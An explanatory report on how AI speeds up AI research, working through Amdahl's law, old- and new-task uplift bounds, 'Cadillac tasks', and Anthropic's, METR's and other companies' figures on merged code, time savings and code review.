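# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research and its researchers

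## What it means for AI to speed up research

Companies that build AI systems also use them in their own research and development (R&D). Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, delegate programming, experiments and data analysis to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Both companies publish figures for how much this helps, based on counts of code, staff polls or test tasks. The reported multiples differ by more than a factor of ten, largely because they measure different things.

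Uplift, the general term for this effect, is the ratio of people's output or speed with AI to what the same people would achieve without it. An uplift of 2 means twice the output in the same time, and an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference.

Companies have tied safety commitments to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models grow more capable, includes a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, calls the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated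 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Forecasts of AI progress also depend on how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions some economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months once AI agents automate the research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

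Outsiders can check little of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative. The public is left with summary figures and must work out what each one measures.

### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to try, such as testing whether a new technique might improve a model or finding what causes some odd behaviour. Second, they design experiments, a stage that includes collecting or generating data and much of the programming. Third, they run the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and people watch it for signs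 of failure and step in when something goes wrong. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. In all four stages, researchers also communicate by writing up findings, reviewing one another's code and agreeing on what to do next.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work more coarsely, into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing model training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Anthropic says Claude is strong at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still much weaker than people at choosing goals. Readers therefore can't infer much about the whole job from a gain on one part unless they know how large that part is.

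### From faster coding to a more productive researcher

AI makes coding faster, which makes researchers more productive, which makes their laboratory more productive, which speeds up AI progress. The gain tends to shrink along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* similarly sorts the company's own figures into the inputs to research (coding agents, data, human labour, computing power), the research process, and the resulting improvements in models. Heavy use of agents is an input, and by itself it is not evidence of how much models improve.

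Coding uplift is the factor by which AI raises the amount of code produced per hour spent coding. It is measured per hour because an engineer who codes for more of the day will produce more code even with no uplift.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output across all parts of the job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, distinguishes two senses. A serial uplift of 3 means AI is as useful as having every researcher work three times as fast at everything, while a parallel uplift of 3 means it is as useful as having three times as many researchers. Serial uplift is more useful because people in a larger team have to coordinate and often wait for one another. Cotra pictures a serial uplift of 10 as a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

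If a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, the four hours of coding shrink to 24 minutes. The other four hours of work don't change, so the day's work takes 4.4 hours. The researcher uplift is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Making coding a hundred times faster would raise it to 1.98. Even instant coding would leave four hours of other work, so the uplift can never exceed 2.

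Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If coding is a share p of the job and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − p) however large s is. Even a modest speedup in one part gives a smaller speedup overall. METR (2026), in a note on how people reallocate their time, describes an engineer who splits the day evenly between documents and code changes. AI doubles the speed of the code changes, so the old day's work takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33.

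Once coding is very fast, its share of the job matters more than further speedup. If coding were 80% of the job, the tenfold speedup would give a researcher uplift of 3.6, and the ceiling would be 5. Kwa uses a share of one half because that is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but he says he is substantially uncertain about it.

The ceiling holds only if each piece of research keeps needing the same amount of code and the same amount of other work. In that case the amount of useful code could not more than double either, because the other work would not keep up with it. Yet Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Unless most of the extra code is not useful, the mix of work must have changed. For instance,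 a researcher might run ten versions of an experiment where she would once have thought hard about which one to run, replacing some of that thought with code that AI writes quickly.

Amdahl's law also explains why the share of work that AI does is not a speedup. Suppose that AI completes nine of a researcher's ten weekly tasks, but the tenth used to take half the week. AI's share of the tasks is 90%, yet the week's work goes at most twice as fast. If AI instead completes no task on its own but halves the time each one takes, its share is zero and the work goes twice as fast. Chan and colleagues expect that people may shift towards verifying what AI has done, and the hours spent verifying reduce the time saved.

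The error can be falsely reassuring. One of METR's (2026) objections to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was that its argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

### From the researcher to the pace of AI progress

When individual researchers become more productive, their laboratory does not become more productive to the same degree. Code that one engineer writes quickly still has to wait for a colleague to review it, and Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. It also reports an explosion of new ideas and tools, far more than its staff can pursue. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed because individuals can improve without the whole company speeding up as much.

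Research progress also depends on computing power, or compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running. Tadepalli and Kwa both use a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress (better algorithms and training methods) is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under that model, doubling effective labour while compute stays the same makes software progress 1.46 times as fast. The exponents are rough, and Cotra treats labour and compute as about equally important in her own estimate.

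The last link leads to research acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress. Models improve partly through better software and partly because companies train them with more compute, and making researchers faster doesn't directly add compute. Cotra therefore estimates that software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

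Put together, these assumptions turn a single fact about code into a series of quite different multiples:

| Starting point | Code | Researcher uplift | Software progress | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding is half the job and becomes ten times faster, with a fixed mix of work | 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Kwa's reading of Anthropic's code count, with a mix that can change | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4–1.5 |

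Both rows assume that AI helps only with coding and that research compute stays the same, so they could be too low. The second row starts from less code but gives a higher result because Kwa assumes that code can partly substitute for other work, so the speedup is no longer capped at 2. His own calculation ends with a software progress speedup of 1.77, which he treats as the overall R&D speedup. The last column applies Cotra's ratio to that number. Kwa also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR think he relies too heavily on a single metric.

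The calculation also works in reverse. Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' effective labour by roughly four to nine. A company that reports progress at twice the old pace is therefore making a much stronger claim than one that reports eight times as much code, even though the number is smaller.

### The counterfactual

Every uplift figure is a ratio between what happened with AI and what would have happened without it. No one observes the second, which is called the counterfactual. An earlier year is a poor substitute, because a company that has grown since then has also hired people, bought compute and improved its tools, and would have become somewhat faster anyway.

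One way to estimate what researchers would have produced without AI is to ask them. Anthropic polled its research staff, asking them to compare their output with what it would have been with no AI models, counting only the kinds of projects they would have taken on anyway. Specifying no AI models fixes the baseline, and limiting the kinds of projects is meant to hold the work constant. But respondents still had to imagine how much they would have produced without AI.

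The alternative is to take AI away from some people, or for some tasks, at random, but this has become difficult. METR (2026) found that developers in its newer study withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI, and one compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead compares a newer model with an older one. It randomly assigned participants to work on the same task with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. This design gives a clean measure of what the newer model adds to the older one, but not of the uplift over no AI, which will be larger if the older model helps at all.

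Even the definition of the counterfactual for research acceleration is open to dispute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. How much of the faster progress is due to AI, and how much to the added compute, depends on whether the company would have bought that compute without AI.

Speedup is also hard to interpret when AI does work that no one would otherwise have done. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of software errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. That estimate implies an enormous speedup, but Anthropic also says the work would not have happened without Claude, so AI did not save anyone four years of labour. The gain is the value of making those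 errors rarer, since they would otherwise have remained.

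## How a changing mix of tasks inflates time savings

People with AI take on work they would not otherwise do, and this distorts estimates based on time saved. The usual method is to estimate how long the tasks someone finished with AI would have taken her without it, then divide by the time she actually spent. A result of 5 does not necessarily mean she has become five times as productive, because without AI she would have spent her day on different tasks.

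### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In a May 2026 note, METR separates three kinds of uplift. Old-task uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the mix of tasks a person did before AI was available, such as on an average working day in 2021. New-task uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the mix she chooses once she has it, including any tasks she still does by hand. Value uplift is the factor by which the value of her work rises when she is free to change the mix.

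Value has a natural unit in some jobs, such as revenue. Where it has none, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, measure it in time: how many times as long would she need without AI to produce work she considers equally valuable? Researcher uplift is about effective output, so value uplift comes closest to it. Unfortunately, time savings alone only reveal the other two. METR's result is that, under certain assumptions,

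old-task uplift ≤ value uplift ≤ new-task uplift.

METR illustrates this with the engineer from the previous section, who splits her day evenly between documents and pull requests (code changes she submits for colleagues to review). Without AI, each document or pull request takes her an hour. With AI, a pull request takes half an hour, and she still splits her day evenly between the two.

| | Documents | Pull requests | Time without AI | Time with AI |
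|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 hours | 8 hours |

Old-task uplift is 8/6, or +33%, and new-task uplift is 12/8, or +50%. Value uplift depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each is worth more when there are more of the other. The value of her day then rises from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66, or +41%.

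The value uplift is at least 33%. With AI, the engineer could finish her old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix, which would give her 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, a third more of each. She chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that output must be worth at least as much to her.

It can't be above 50% either. Without AI, the new day's work would take twelve hours, so she could have fitted two-thirds of it into her old eight-hour day. She chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so two-thirds of the new day's work is worth no more than the old day's work, and all of it is worth at most one and a half times as much. Both arguments rely only on what she chose over the alternatives, not on the square-root formula.

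Economists first worked this out for inflation. When coffee gets more expensive, some people switch to tea. A statistician who prices last year's shopping basket at this year's prices will overstate the increase in money people need to live as well as before, because they no longer buy that basket. Using this year's basket understates the increase. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, credits both bounds to the Russian economist A. A. Konüs, who in 1924 defined the true change in the cost of living as the change in the minimum spending needed for a given standard of living. METR's result is the same theorem with hours in place of prices. Old-task and new-task uplift are the inverses of the price indexes that use the old and new baskets, respectively.

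### When the ordering fails

The ordering holds if people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose the mix of tasks that produces the most value. Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. Without this last assumption, value uplift depends on whether it measures the time AI saves in reaching the old level of value or the new one. Old-task uplift is then a lower bound only on value uplift at the old level, and new-task uplift is an upper bound only on value uplift at the new level.

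Mistaken beliefs can do more harm. Suppose the engineer wrongly thinks AI has made her much faster at documents, and so switches to six documents and four pull requests a day. This still takes eight hours with AI and would take ten without it. Her new-task uplift is 1.25, below her old-task uplift of 1.33. Under the square-root formula, her value uplift is only 1.22, lower than both. She would have produced more value by spending the eight hours on her old mix of tasks.

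METR lists several reasons why something like this could happen. People act on the speedup they perceive. They may also spend time on AI now because they expect to get better at using it, in which case their current mix of tasks is weak evidence of their current productivity. Good incentives are also hard to set. For example, an engineer whose manager counts pull requests will probably write more than are worth writing. Finally, there is no standard way to divide work into tasks, and the answer can depend on which division is used.

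### A fivefold speedup and the Fisher index

The two bounds are fairly close in the first example, but the gap widens as the speedup grows. In METR's second example, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, and AI cuts the pull request to one hour. Under the square-root formula, an even split of time is still best, so the engineer goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 of each. Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, while her new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI.

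| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old-task uplift | 1.33 (+33%) | 1.67 (+67%) |
| Value uplift | 1.41 (+41%) | 2.24 (+124%) |
| New-task uplift | 1.50 (+50%) | 3.00 (+200%) |
| Geometric mean of old-task and new-task uplift | 1.41 | 2.24 |

The last row is the square root of the product of the two time-based factors: √(1.33 × 1.50) = 1.41 and √(1.67 × 3.00) = 2.24. Economists call this average the Fisher index. It equals the value uplift in both cases, and if it always did, one could calculate the value uplift from time savings alone.

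Diewert shows that the Fisher index is exact when people choose the best mix and value is the square root of a weighted sum of products of pairs of quantities (each quantity may also pair with itself). The square root of documents times pull requests is about the simplest formula of this kind. In *On the problem of the purchasing power of money*, Diewert and Zelenyuk (2023) trace the result to a 1926 paper by Konüs and the mathematician S. S. Byushgens, which they translated from Russian. For other formulas, the Fisher index is an approximation, which Diewert expects to be good when the old and new mixes are fairly close.

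With AI they may be far apart. How far depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one kind of work can replace another. At zero, people need the tasks in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. At 1, the share of time spent on each task stays the same, as in METR's two examples. Above 1, people move their time towards whatever has become faster. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the value uplift for a constant elasticity ε as

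((1 − s) + s·β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)),

where s is the share of time the task took before AI and β is its speedup.

Suppose a task takes 1% of a researcher's day, AI makes it a hundred times faster, and the elasticity is 2. The formula gives a value uplift of 1.99, and she now spends half her day on the task. Her old-task uplift is 1.01 and her new-task uplift is about 51. The Fisher index is 7.2, more than three times the true value uplift, so it is least reliable when time savings appear largest.

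Even for moderate speedups, it matters a lot whether someone measures the share of time before or after people have adjusted to AI. Cunningham calculates the gain when AI makes 10% of the work five times faster:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the 10% is the share before AI | Gain if the 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
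| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

When tasks substitute easily for one another, people spend a larger share of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up. If those tasks took 10% of their time before AI, the gain is large. But if they take 10% after AI, they must have taken only about 2% before, and most of the apparent saving is on work that people didn't previously do. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up tasks like these, which took little time before AI.

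### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham compares AI to a change that lowers the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota and leaves other car prices the same. A Toyota driver who now buys the Cadillac hasn't saved the difference between its old and new prices, because she would never have paid the old one. She gains only as much as she values the Cadillac over the Toyota.

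Suppose an app would take 200 hours to write by hand and one hour with AI, and its owner would spend at most three hours to have it. Counting the time saved on new tasks would put AI's benefit at 199 hours, but the owner is better off by only two hours' worth of work. Cunningham and Whitfill show that this overstatement has no upper limit when people did none of the task before AI and do a lot of it afterwards.

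One of the two saw this first-hand when he started building personal apps, once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Apps that would once have taken him months now took minutes, but they describe the change in value as modest. He had built essentially no such apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little relative to the time they would have taken. They suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

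The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 800 error fixes. If the company knew about the errors and chose not to spend four years of labour fixing them, the fixes were probably worth less to it than that labour. The argument is weaker when no one can tell in advance how valuable a piece of work will be, which is common in research.

Cunningham proposes two ways to find out how much of the new work is like this. One is to ask people which tasks they would choose with and without AI. The other is to add a delay of a few minutes to each task and see which ones people drop. If someone drops a task because of a five-minute delay, it was worth little more to them than the time it already took.

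### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

The mix of tasks can also change in ways that a study's categories don't show. METR makes this criticism of Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. They sampled 100,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. On these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%, a fivefold speedup.

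Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks in each US occupation, and weighted each task by its share of working time and wages. They concluded that current AI models could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity over ten years, if every workplace adopted them within that time.

In METR's reconstruction of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up around 11% of work, weighted by wages. A fivefold speedup on those tasks gives a gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or a little under 18% (METR gives roughly 17%). The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard rule in economics for adding up small productivity gains. Applying the rule to a speedup this large amounts to assuming an elasticity of 1. If people kept their old mix of tasks, the same inputs would give a gain of only about 10%.

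METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, even though its weights describe jobs as they were before AI, which might suggest that it is too low. This is because each O*NET task is a group of many different tasks. One such group covers preparing invoices, reports, memos and other documents. Claude may well make writing a memo from source material the user supplies five times faster, but that doesn't mean it speeds up everything in the group as much.

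Suppose a worker spends ten hours a week on documents. Before AI, one of those hours goes to memos of the kind Claude can speed up fivefold, and nine go to documents it can't help with. After AI, she writes many more memos and spends five hours on each kind of document. All her conversations with Claude show a fivefold speedup, so the calculation applies that speedup to all ten hours. Yet the documents she wrote each week before AI would now take 9.2 hours, an old-task uplift of 1.09. METR concludes that if people substitute enough within these groups, a speedup of any size in the conversations is compatible with almost no gain in value.

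*The Anthropic Economic Index report*, a later paper by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, doesn't resolve this. METR notes that it calculates bounds for different elasticities but still assumes a single speedup for all the work within an O*NET task.

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge other problems with the estimate. People probably bring Claude the tasks it is best at. Claude's time estimates are also imprecise. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, the correlation between estimated and actual times (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.46 for Claude's estimates and 0.67 for the developers' own, and Claude's tended to be too high. Claude also has no record of the time users spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation ends. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) argues for comparing two whole workflows, with and without AI, each followed until someone uses the output. Otherwise,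 a worker who skips the checking can appear to save time.

### METR's own coding transcripts

METR applied a similar method to its own technical staff and looked more closely at which work they would have done anyway. The study covers 5,305 transcripts of seven people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. For each person and day, METR divided the time the finished work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it with AI.

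To estimate the time with AI, the author counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if she was directing several agents. To estimate the time without AI, the author used GPT-4o to shorten the transcripts and GPT-5 to judge how long an experienced software engineer who knew the project would have needed. GPT-5 was instructed to leave out failed or abandoned work and any effort spent managing the agents.

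The resulting central estimates of time savings for the seven people ranged from 2.1x to 11.6x, with a median of 3.9x. Allowing for day-to-day variation widened the range to about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest estimate averaged more than two main agents at once and over eleven hours a day with Claude Code. Such parallel work is also a problem for trials that give people one task at a time.

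The author calls these figures soft upper bounds on how much more productive the staff became. One reason is that the judge probably overestimates the time without AI. Five staff members supplied 34 estimates for comparison. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, but most were higher. METR's staff also specialise in the work they do, so they would have needed less time than a generic experienced engineer. When several of them estimated their own time savings for a few days' work, every estimate was below the central figure from the transcripts.

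Cadillac tasks also inflate time savings. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them were work they would not have done without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. If that work had no value, counting only the rest would cut this person's time savings factor nearly in half. Eight pull requests are a tiny sample, but staff in Anthropic's internal survey also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work that Claude assisted with.

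The transcripts also don't cover the time people spend working without Claude Code. The person with the median factor of 3.9 used it for just under two hours on an active day. If AI made no difference to the rest of an eight-hour day, the new-task uplift for the whole day would be about 1.7. For the person with the lowest factor, who used it for an hour and a quarter, it would be under 1.2. These figures are for new tasks, so the value uplift could be even lower.

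The bounds are soft because some errors could go the other way. For example, someone who gets even more help from AI on tasks other than coding could have a higher overall uplift than the transcripts suggest, though the author doubts this was true of these seven people. The sample is also small and comes from a single organisation that studies AI. The author suggested asking developers directly how much more valuable their output has become, and METR (2026) has since asked 349 workers separate questions about speed and value.

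## Counting merged code, and what the count implies

Estimates of time saved depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. A company can avoid that guess by using a throughput metric, which counts finished output per unit of time, usually per person. Anthropic publishes one that counts the lines of code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase.

### Anthropic's count

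Anthropic's figure of an eightfold increase in code per engineer comes from a June 2026 essay, which also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code and not just suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Kwa puts output per engineer at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

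The essay's main text compares the second quarter with 2024 and treats 2021–2024 as one flat period, but its introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025. If output was flat through 2024, choosing 2024 or 2021–2024 makes almost no difference. Including 2025 would lower the multiple a little. If output climbed during 2025 to 2.5 times the old level, the equally weighted average of the five years was at most 1.3 times the old level. Eight times the 2024 level would then be at least six times the five-year average.

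The 80% is the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company calls this figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and because the other lines include automatically generated code that no person typed. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

If an engineer merges eight times as much code as she did in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times her 2024 total. She is unlikely to be typing more by hand than she did before she had Claude, which suggests that the tracing gaps and the generated code are substantial.

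Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, but adds that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write.

The company has since published much higher numbers in the filing for its stock-market listing. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024. A rise from 8 to 45 times in one quarter would be more than fivefold, so the two figures may not count the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution in the filing or say how much generated code reaches production without human editing. Anthropic also states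 in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

### The share of code that AI writes

The share of code that AI writes depends heavily on which code the company counts. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined an earlier claim of this kind. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then clarified that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

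Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates, partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI was then writing about half of the merged lines of code across the company. The share would have been closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts. The post recommends that Anthropic publish the number in a more formal document and specify what it includes. The June 2026 essay partly does this.

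Redwood's author also guesses that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort, which raises AI's share much more than it raises useful output. Employees also use the company's own tools as much as possible to learn and test them. One reader replied that a gain below fourfold would be surprising if AI wrote 90% of the committed code, since engineers are still responsible for the quality of what they submit. But engineers can submit good code that they would not have bothered to write without AI.

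### Longer code and less useful code

AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, gives a rough idea of how many more. For the ten developers who completed tasks of both kinds, Kwa estimates that the code they added was 1.83 times as long with AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though he calls the central estimate sketchy. Correcting an eightfold increase in code for this extra length leaves a 4.4-fold increase, with a range of 3.1 to 6.6.

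The trial used much older models, so today's factor could be different. Kwa doubts it's much above 2. He argues that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was only 2.5 times the old level. The later rise to 8 times can't come from replacing concise human code with wordy AI code if little human code was left to replace, and he has heard that the newer models aren't much wordier. I find this fairly convincing as long as people still trim what the models write.

 

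That condition may not hold. Kwa concedes that researchers who merge code very quickly may have no time to read it, which could bloat it further. One commenter on his analysis guessed that the excess was 25–66% for the same function, or 50–100% with the extra tests and instruction files that AI produces, and expected people to tidy research code less than production code. As an easy test, another suggested having an AI delete every line it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does, then comparing how much each sample shrinks.

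Code can also be concise and still contribute little. Much of it may come from Cadillac tasks, which people do only because they take little effort with AI. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check.

He calculates a minimum value for such code. Suppose AI makes it 25 times as fast to write. Someone who uses her time well would write it only if an hour spent on it produced at least as much value as an hour spent writing core code by hand, so each line must be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, as much as a line of core code. This minimum is too low to show that the total value of code rose much. If every line beyond the 2024 level were worth 4% of an old one, eight times as much code would be worth only 1.28 times as much.

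Some merged code is valuable to the company but doesn't speed up research. Anthropic's count covers its whole codebase, and one commenter suspects that most of the new code is for products such as Claude Code. Another commenter, who builds software with agents, reports that their team's bottleneck is now product ideas. The team tests more ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

### Who is in the average

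Anthropic's chart divides merged code by the number of people who authored a change in the previous twelve months. Kwa notes that salespeople who start coding would lower this average unless they write more than the average engineer, while occasional contributors who stop coding would raise it. He thinks the second effect is unlikely to be large.

The first kind is probably happening. Inc. Russia reports on a company study in which Anthropic says coding tools now let staff without technical training build software. On its own, this would make the eightfold figure too low for engineers. The same study shows that junior staff have fallen from 21% to 14% of the technical departments since the start of 2025. This shift could raise or lower the average, since senior engineers may code faster but also spend more time on design and review.

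Anthropic's workforce also grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to figures that Infobae cites. Most of the people in the recent average were therefore not there for the baseline. This creates a selection effect, because the newcomers may differ from the earlier staff in ways unrelated to AI.

Finally, Kwa points out that the figure for the "typical" engineer is total code divided by contributors, so it may not describe the median person. If a tenth of engineers ran many agents and merged 62 times as much code as before, while everyone else merged twice as much, the average would still be eight times as much.

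### What happens to review

Code enters the count only when someone merges it, so the count also depends on how strictly the company reviews code. If reviewers can't keep up, finished work waits and the count is too low. If the company responds by reviewing less, the count rises even though no one is producing more.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change before it can merge. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so the checks are useful. But the process for merging a change in 2026 differs from the one in 2024.

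Public code gives some idea of how human review is changing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappears when weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators (the name suggests people who run many agents), the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

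### A company that set out to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses much better data than Anthropic has published. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that the company would use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

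Like Anthropic's figure, this ratio includes the effects of everything else that changed over the period. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed constant. Their main estimate is 1.46, which is about half of the raw increase on a logarithmic scale.

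The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Nine months after adoption, the estimated effect was 1.99. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as an effect of the time period rather than of AI. Anthropic has published no comparison group, but its output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so an older trend is unlikely to explain much of its eightfold rise.

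The study also tests whether developers reached the target by gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they did not split their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. By April 2026, AI use accounted for about 2.2 times as many lines per developer but only 1.8 times as many pull requests, so counting lines would have made the gain look larger. Some of the difference may come from more verbose code, but longer pull requests may also do more.

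Code review changed the most. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. None of the study's checks measures the value of the extra code.

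By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but output had only doubled, even by the raw count. This supports Redwood's view that a 90% share can accompany a modest gain. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In repositories created before 2022, the gain from adoption was only 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 44% in newer ones.

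### From lines of code to released software

The measured gain shrinks as the unit gets closer to a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks. Adding up the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, gives these totals:

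| Unit | Output with AI relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The result for agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, is especially useful for interpreting Anthropic's figure. These agents alone raised lines of code by a factor of 8.4, close to Anthropic's eightfold increase, but they raised pull requests by a factor of only 1.65 and releases by 1.2.

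Verbosity can explain part of the gap between lines and commits, but not why commits rose so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human work between stages, such as reviewing and integrating changes. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some of these bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people still have to complete.

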